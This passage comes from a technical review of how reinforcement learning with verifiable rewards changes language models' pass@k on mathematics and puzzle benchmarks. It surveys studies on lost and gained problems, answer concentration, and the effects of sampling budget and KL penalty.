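Every trained model lost more problems than it gained, although most problems stayed in the same category. On AIME 2024, the base model of ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) within 8,192 attempts, and the trained model solved 25 (83.3%).

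Some of the gains and losses are luck. If both models had a success probability of 1/8,192 on a problem and each drew 8,192 samples, there would be a 23% chance of counting the problem as gained and the same chance of counting it as lost. This luck affects both columns equally, so it cannot explain a split as uneven as 48 to 175 or 26 to 86. The split of 16 to 23 for the Phi-4 model could easily be chance.

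Wu and colleagues also followed one training run across checkpoints, with 256 samples per problem. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over the run.

### Why exact tilting cannot explain the losses

Exact tilting under a 0/1 reward never lowers pass@k, as proved earlier, so the losses must come from the training procedure. For example, updates may make correct but unsampled traces less likely, or problems may interfere with one another. A strict penalty could keep successes rare, and too few samples could leave them undiscovered, but neither alone would make them rarer than under the base model.

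For example, Wu and colleagues tested both models on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. In a task on evaluating power functions, the base model solved every problem within 32 attempts at each. ProRL solved 90% within eight attempts and no more within 1,024. Its chance of solving each remaining problem on a given attempt is therefore probably below 0.3%, although the base model had solved them all.

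The proof assumes that answers are sampled directly from each model, but Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and excluded the least likely tokens at each position. These settings can in principle turn a gain into a loss, because tilting may favour a first step that leads to many different correct endings even when the most likely single ending after that step is wrong. This could change the result on individual problems, but it is unlikely to have caused most of the losses.

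The training data alone do not explain the losses either. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same data set using either DAPO or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions. With 256 samples per problem, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2% of problems, the fine-tuned model 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.1%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because fine-tuning also supplies solutions that the base model might not have found.

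### Gains at the largest budgets

NVIDIA's researchers argue that earlier experiments were too short and too narrow, and that long training on varied tasks can expand what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues report that the NVIDIA researchers found new reasoning patterns after ProRL training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Wu and colleagues' results on Reasoning Gym support the claim of expansion on some tasks and count against it on others.

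| Task | One attempt, base / ProRL | Largest budget | At that budget, base / ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard version | 12% / 96% | 2,048 | 100% / 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18% | 8,192 | 100% / 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% / 88% | 4,096 | 90% / 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2.4% / 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% / 49.2% |
| One-dimensional pattern puzzles | 1.0% / 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% / 68.0% |
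| Counting animals' legs | 4% / 28% | 1,024 | 40% / 30% |

On the hard version of graph colouring, the model often needed many attempts to find a solution before training, but found one almost every time afterwards. This is a large practical gain, even though the model eventually solved every problem with or without training.

Correct solutions were rarer in the 20-vertex version. The base model solved 41% of these problems within 1,024 attempts and 76% within 2,048, so a typical problem had a success probability of around 0.05%. ProRL solved 88% of them on the first attempt. Exact tilting at β = 0.1 would raise 0.05% to about 92%, so ProRL's gain is within the ceiling even at that fairly strict penalty. Sampling could also find correct solutions, since on average one group of 16 attempts in about 125 would contain a success. Practice on easier graphs could shorten the search.

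ProRL still led the base model on Boxnet at 16,384 attempts per problem. However, the base model at 16,384 attempts roughly matched ProRL at 512, and it needed about 16 attempts to match ProRL's single attempt. Multiplying every small success probability by 20 or 30 would produce a lead of roughly this size, and a β of about 0.3 would allow such a multiplier. A lead that persists at the largest budget could therefore mean either that training created solutions outside the base model's reach or that nobody has yet sampled the base model often enough.

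Wu and colleagues suggest that these gains may have come from learning to combine steps that the model could already perform separately, which would fit the step model, or from learning to write answers in the form the verifier accepts. ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym data and usually followed the expected format, while the base model often did not. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the answer checker more flexible before comparing the models. Without such changes, some of the apparent gains in reasoning would have come from better formatting.

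The leg-counting task shows the opposite pattern. ProRL solved 30% of the problems within two attempts and still only 30% within 1,024, while the base model's solve rate rose slowly from 4% to 40%. The answers are whole numbers, so some of the base model's late successes may have been lucky guesses. ProRL's answers had become more consistent, including on problems it got wrong.

### A stricter test of the crossover

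Plots of pass@k can appear to show a crossover that the data do not establish. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026), Yang tested whether the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. The test covered all values of k jointly, because estimates at neighbouring values reuse the same samples. Of nine trained models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one met this standard. It did so narrowly, and its result did not survive a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had studied four of the nine models.

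The lack of a significant result is weak evidence that there was no loss. Yang calculated that, even with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size estimated for ProRL. Adding problems would have raised that chance much more than taking more samples of each.

The limit on response length also affected the results, because a short limit hid some of what the base model could do. At 8,000 tokens, 31% of one base model's responses were cut off, compared with 12% of those from its trained version, DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a significant one at 32,000.

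Yang then sampled 128 responses to each of 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. ProRL led its base model by 11.4 percentage points at k = 1 and trailed it by 2.1 at k = 128. DeepScaleR, which has the same base model, went from 7.6 points ahead to 2.0 behind. Both crossovers were significant. Two 7-billion-parameter models had no significant loss. At k = 128, AceReason-7B was still slightly ahead of its base model, and Skywork-OR1-7B was level with its own. Wu and colleagues did find losses for these two models, but the results do not contradict each other, because the two sets of problems overlap only in part and Wu and colleagues drew far more samples per problem.

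### Stuck on a wrong answer

Under exact tilting, two problems with the same c have the same success probability after training. Two AIME problems in Yang's data show how far training can depart from this. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, but ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The odds of success rose about 37-fold for the first problem and probably fell to less than a fifth of their original value for the second. The two halves of the samples agreed, so the difference was not due to sampling chance.

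This variation helps explain how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose two problems each start with a 1% success probability, and training raises one to 10% and lowers the other to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 5%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%, because the first problem was already likely to be solved within 256 attempts and the second now almost never is.

ProRL solved 11 of the 1,060 problems that its base model had missed in 128 attempts, and missed 33 that the base model had solved. ProRL would probably solve some of these 33 with more samples, since a model with a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing 128 times in a row. But in an earlier test with the 16,000-token limit, ProRL missed 22 problems that the base model had solved, and it still hadn't solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts each.

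On the lost problems, the trained models often repeated the same wrong answer. For ProRL and DeepScaleR, the most common wrong answer to each of these problems made up just over half of the responses on average, and in half the cases it had also been the base model's most common wrong answer. Unfinished answers and formatting errors did not cause the losses. More than 99% of the responses ended normally with an answer in the right form, and Yang found no correct answers that the verifier had missed.

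Exact tilting preserves the relative probabilities of incorrect traces, so it could not produce this concentration. In shorter training runs on a different base model, Yang found that GRPO reduced the average number of different answers per problem from 18 to about 4, compared with 8.6 after supervised fine-tuning.

Yang also gave ProRL the beginnings of the base model's correct solutions to nine of the problems that ProRL persistently failed. The first 128 tokens never led to a correct answer. The first 2,048 did in only 2% of attempts, and the first 4,096, often nearly the whole solution, did in 17%. In one case, the model derived the step needed for the right answer, then expressed doubt about it and returned to its usual wrong answer. Hints from a known solution helped during training in POPE, but they would probably help little with these problems after training.

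### Methods lost at the first step

In some tasks, by contrast, a hint of a few tokens can bring back a lost solution. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle where a player combines three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure the share a model found in 320 samples per problem. The table covers two training runs on models with 3 billion parameters.

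| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Early training increased the variety of solutions, partly because fewer than 3% of the base model's responses were in the required format. Later training reduced this variety, while pass@1 kept rising for much of the run. Comparing only the base model with the end of the PPO run would have shown gains in all three columns. At step 275, the model could still solve 64% of the problems it had solved at step 50, but produced only 31% of the individual solutions it had found then.

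Zhou and Li found most of this change at the start of the response. During the PPO run, the log-probability per token of fixed solution texts fell by 4.5 nats for tokens before the first calculation and by 0.28 nats for tokens after it. A fall of 4.5 nats makes a token about 90 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.1 and 0.7 nats.

To test whether the model could still use the neglected methods, Zhou and Li gave it only the first number and operation. Late in the PPO run, this raised its rate of completing such solutions from 1.8% to 21.2%. The earlier checkpoint, given the same kind of opening, succeeded only 11.3% of the time. Training had thus made the model better at completing these solutions but less likely to start them.

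This resembles the 20-step example, where an unlikely first step made the whole solution rare. It also makes the loss partly reversible. Mixing some of the late model's layers with those from step 50 increased the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. But Countdown solutions are short, and on longer mathematics problems Zhou and Li found that later steps were also an obstacle. This fits Yang's failure to rescue solutions with long correct beginnings.

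### Successes that do not lead to learning

The sampling limit concerns how long it takes to find a correct trace, but finding one may not be enough for the model to learn the problem. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied training problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if training had sampled at least one correct trace for it but the final model still solved it less than 10% of the time. To reduce the effect of chance, they did each training run three times and counted only problems with the same outcome in all three.

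For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable by this definition and 26% were learnable. The figures were 22% and 32% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and 17% and 14% for a Qwen model of the same size. For nearly half of its hard problems, the larger Qwen model produced no correct trace in at least one run.

Training on more successes did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues sampled four times as many traces and reused earlier successes, so that every group of eight in an update contained exactly one correct trace. Only the learnable problems still improved. Using groups of 64, supervised training on correct solutions from another model, removing the KL penalty, and loosening the clipping did not close the gap either. The correct traces for unlearnable problems were about as likely under the starting model as those for other problems,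 so unusually low trace probability did not cause the gap.

Chen and colleagues calculated how each problem's correct traces would change the network's parameters. The changes were similar across easy problems, but those for each unlearnable problem were unlike those for almost any other problem, so training on the rest of the set did little to help the model solve it. Many of the correct answers also came with incoherent or mistaken reasoning. If those answers were lucky, reinforcing their traces would not teach the model a method. Barzilai and colleagues suggest that rewarding such traces may help explain why training results depend so much on the base model.

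"Unlearnable" is a strong word for these results, since a problem whose success rate rises from 1% to 9% still counts as unlearnable. Chen and colleagues also mention that, in longer runs, success on some of these problems rose sharply while performance on the validation problems fell. The models could apparently learn these answers, but lost some general ability in the process.

### Varying the starting probability and the penalty

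The comparisons above did not control the models' starting probabilities. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) did so in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by training small language models from scratch on 9 million simulated games. In each game, an obstacle such as a locked chest has a usual tool, which works 80% of the time. In 5% of cases the rule has changed, and only a second tool works. After two failures with the usual tool, the best choice is to switch. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a switch at this point, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000.

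Training then used GRPO with no KL penalty and 102,400 attempts per run. In most runs, the model learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none. The expected number of successful groups, calculated from the base model before training, predicted which runs would succeed. A group is successful if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

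As calculated earlier, the first success takes 1/c samples on average. If successes are rare enough that a group seldom contains two, 35 successful groups take about 35/c samples. At c = 10⁻⁴, that is 350,000 samples, compared with 10,000 for the first success. The number 35 is specific to this game and training method, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it.

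How a run divides its attempts among problems also matters. With groups of 4 or 16, nine of ten runs learned to switch, but with groups of 256, only one of ten did. The total number of attempts was the same, so groups of 256 covered only 400 problems, and the rule had changed in only about 20 of those. Presenting each of the 400 problems eight times, which also meant eight times as many attempts, raised the number of successful runs from one to ten.

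When the switch appeared only once in 232 decisions in the training games, no run learned it with the usual number of attempts, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as many. In the unsuccessful runs with rare switches, training reduced the probability of switching by a quarter to a half because it kept rewarding the usual tool. Training with too few samples can therefore make a rare solution less likely, even though exact tilting would make it more likely.

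In one successful run, the model never tried the second tool for one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. All the rules require the same skill, so successes on one help with the others. This may be why a simple count of successes works so well here but not for the unlearnable problems, where the model learned little from its successes that it could use elsewhere.

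A strong KL penalty raised the number of successful groups needed by a factor of about 1.5. Yang compared two GRPO runs with groups of four that differed only in β, using much smaller values. On 3,000 new mathematics problems, the run with β = 0.001 first fell behind the base model at k = 214, and the run with β = 0.0001 did so at k = 216. At k = 4,096, they trailed the base model by 10 and 14 problems, respectively, and neither deficit was statistically significant.

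This similarity is expected from the ceiling, because exact tilting at either value would solve practically every problem that the base model can solve in 4,096 attempts. The comparison therefore does not test the ceiling. For a problem with c = 0.001, β must rise to about 0.14 before the ideal success rate falls to 50%. A direct test would vary β around that value on problems with known c and train until the policy stopped changing.

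### What a run of failures leaves open

A model may have a small chance of solving a problem even if none of its sampled attempts succeed. Of the 48 problems that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained in Wu and colleagues' comparison, 39 were outside mathematics, where the budget was at most 2,048 samples. After 2,048 failures, c could still be as high as 0.15%, and exact tilting at β = 0.1 would raise that to 97%. The solutions to those 39 problems may therefore have been only moderately rare before training. Likewise, the trained model may still have a small chance of solving the problems it lost.

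Sampling settings can make a correct solution impossible in a test even if the model gives it a positive probability. Yue and colleagues, Yang, and Wu and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. If every correct solution needs a discarded token, no number of samples will produce one. For some of the problems that ProRL kept failing, Yang drew 2,048 samples without this restriction, and 13 problems still had no success.

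Predictions from smaller samples are unreliable for the same reason. Whether a problem has a success probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, 256 attempts will usually all fail. With 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% for the first probability and 4% for the second. Yang fitted a statistical model to 256 samples per problem to predict the results at 4,096. The prediction was that the model trained by supervised fine-tuning would fall slightly behind its base model, but when Yang drew the additional samples, the fine-tuned model was ahead by 24 of the 3,000 problems.
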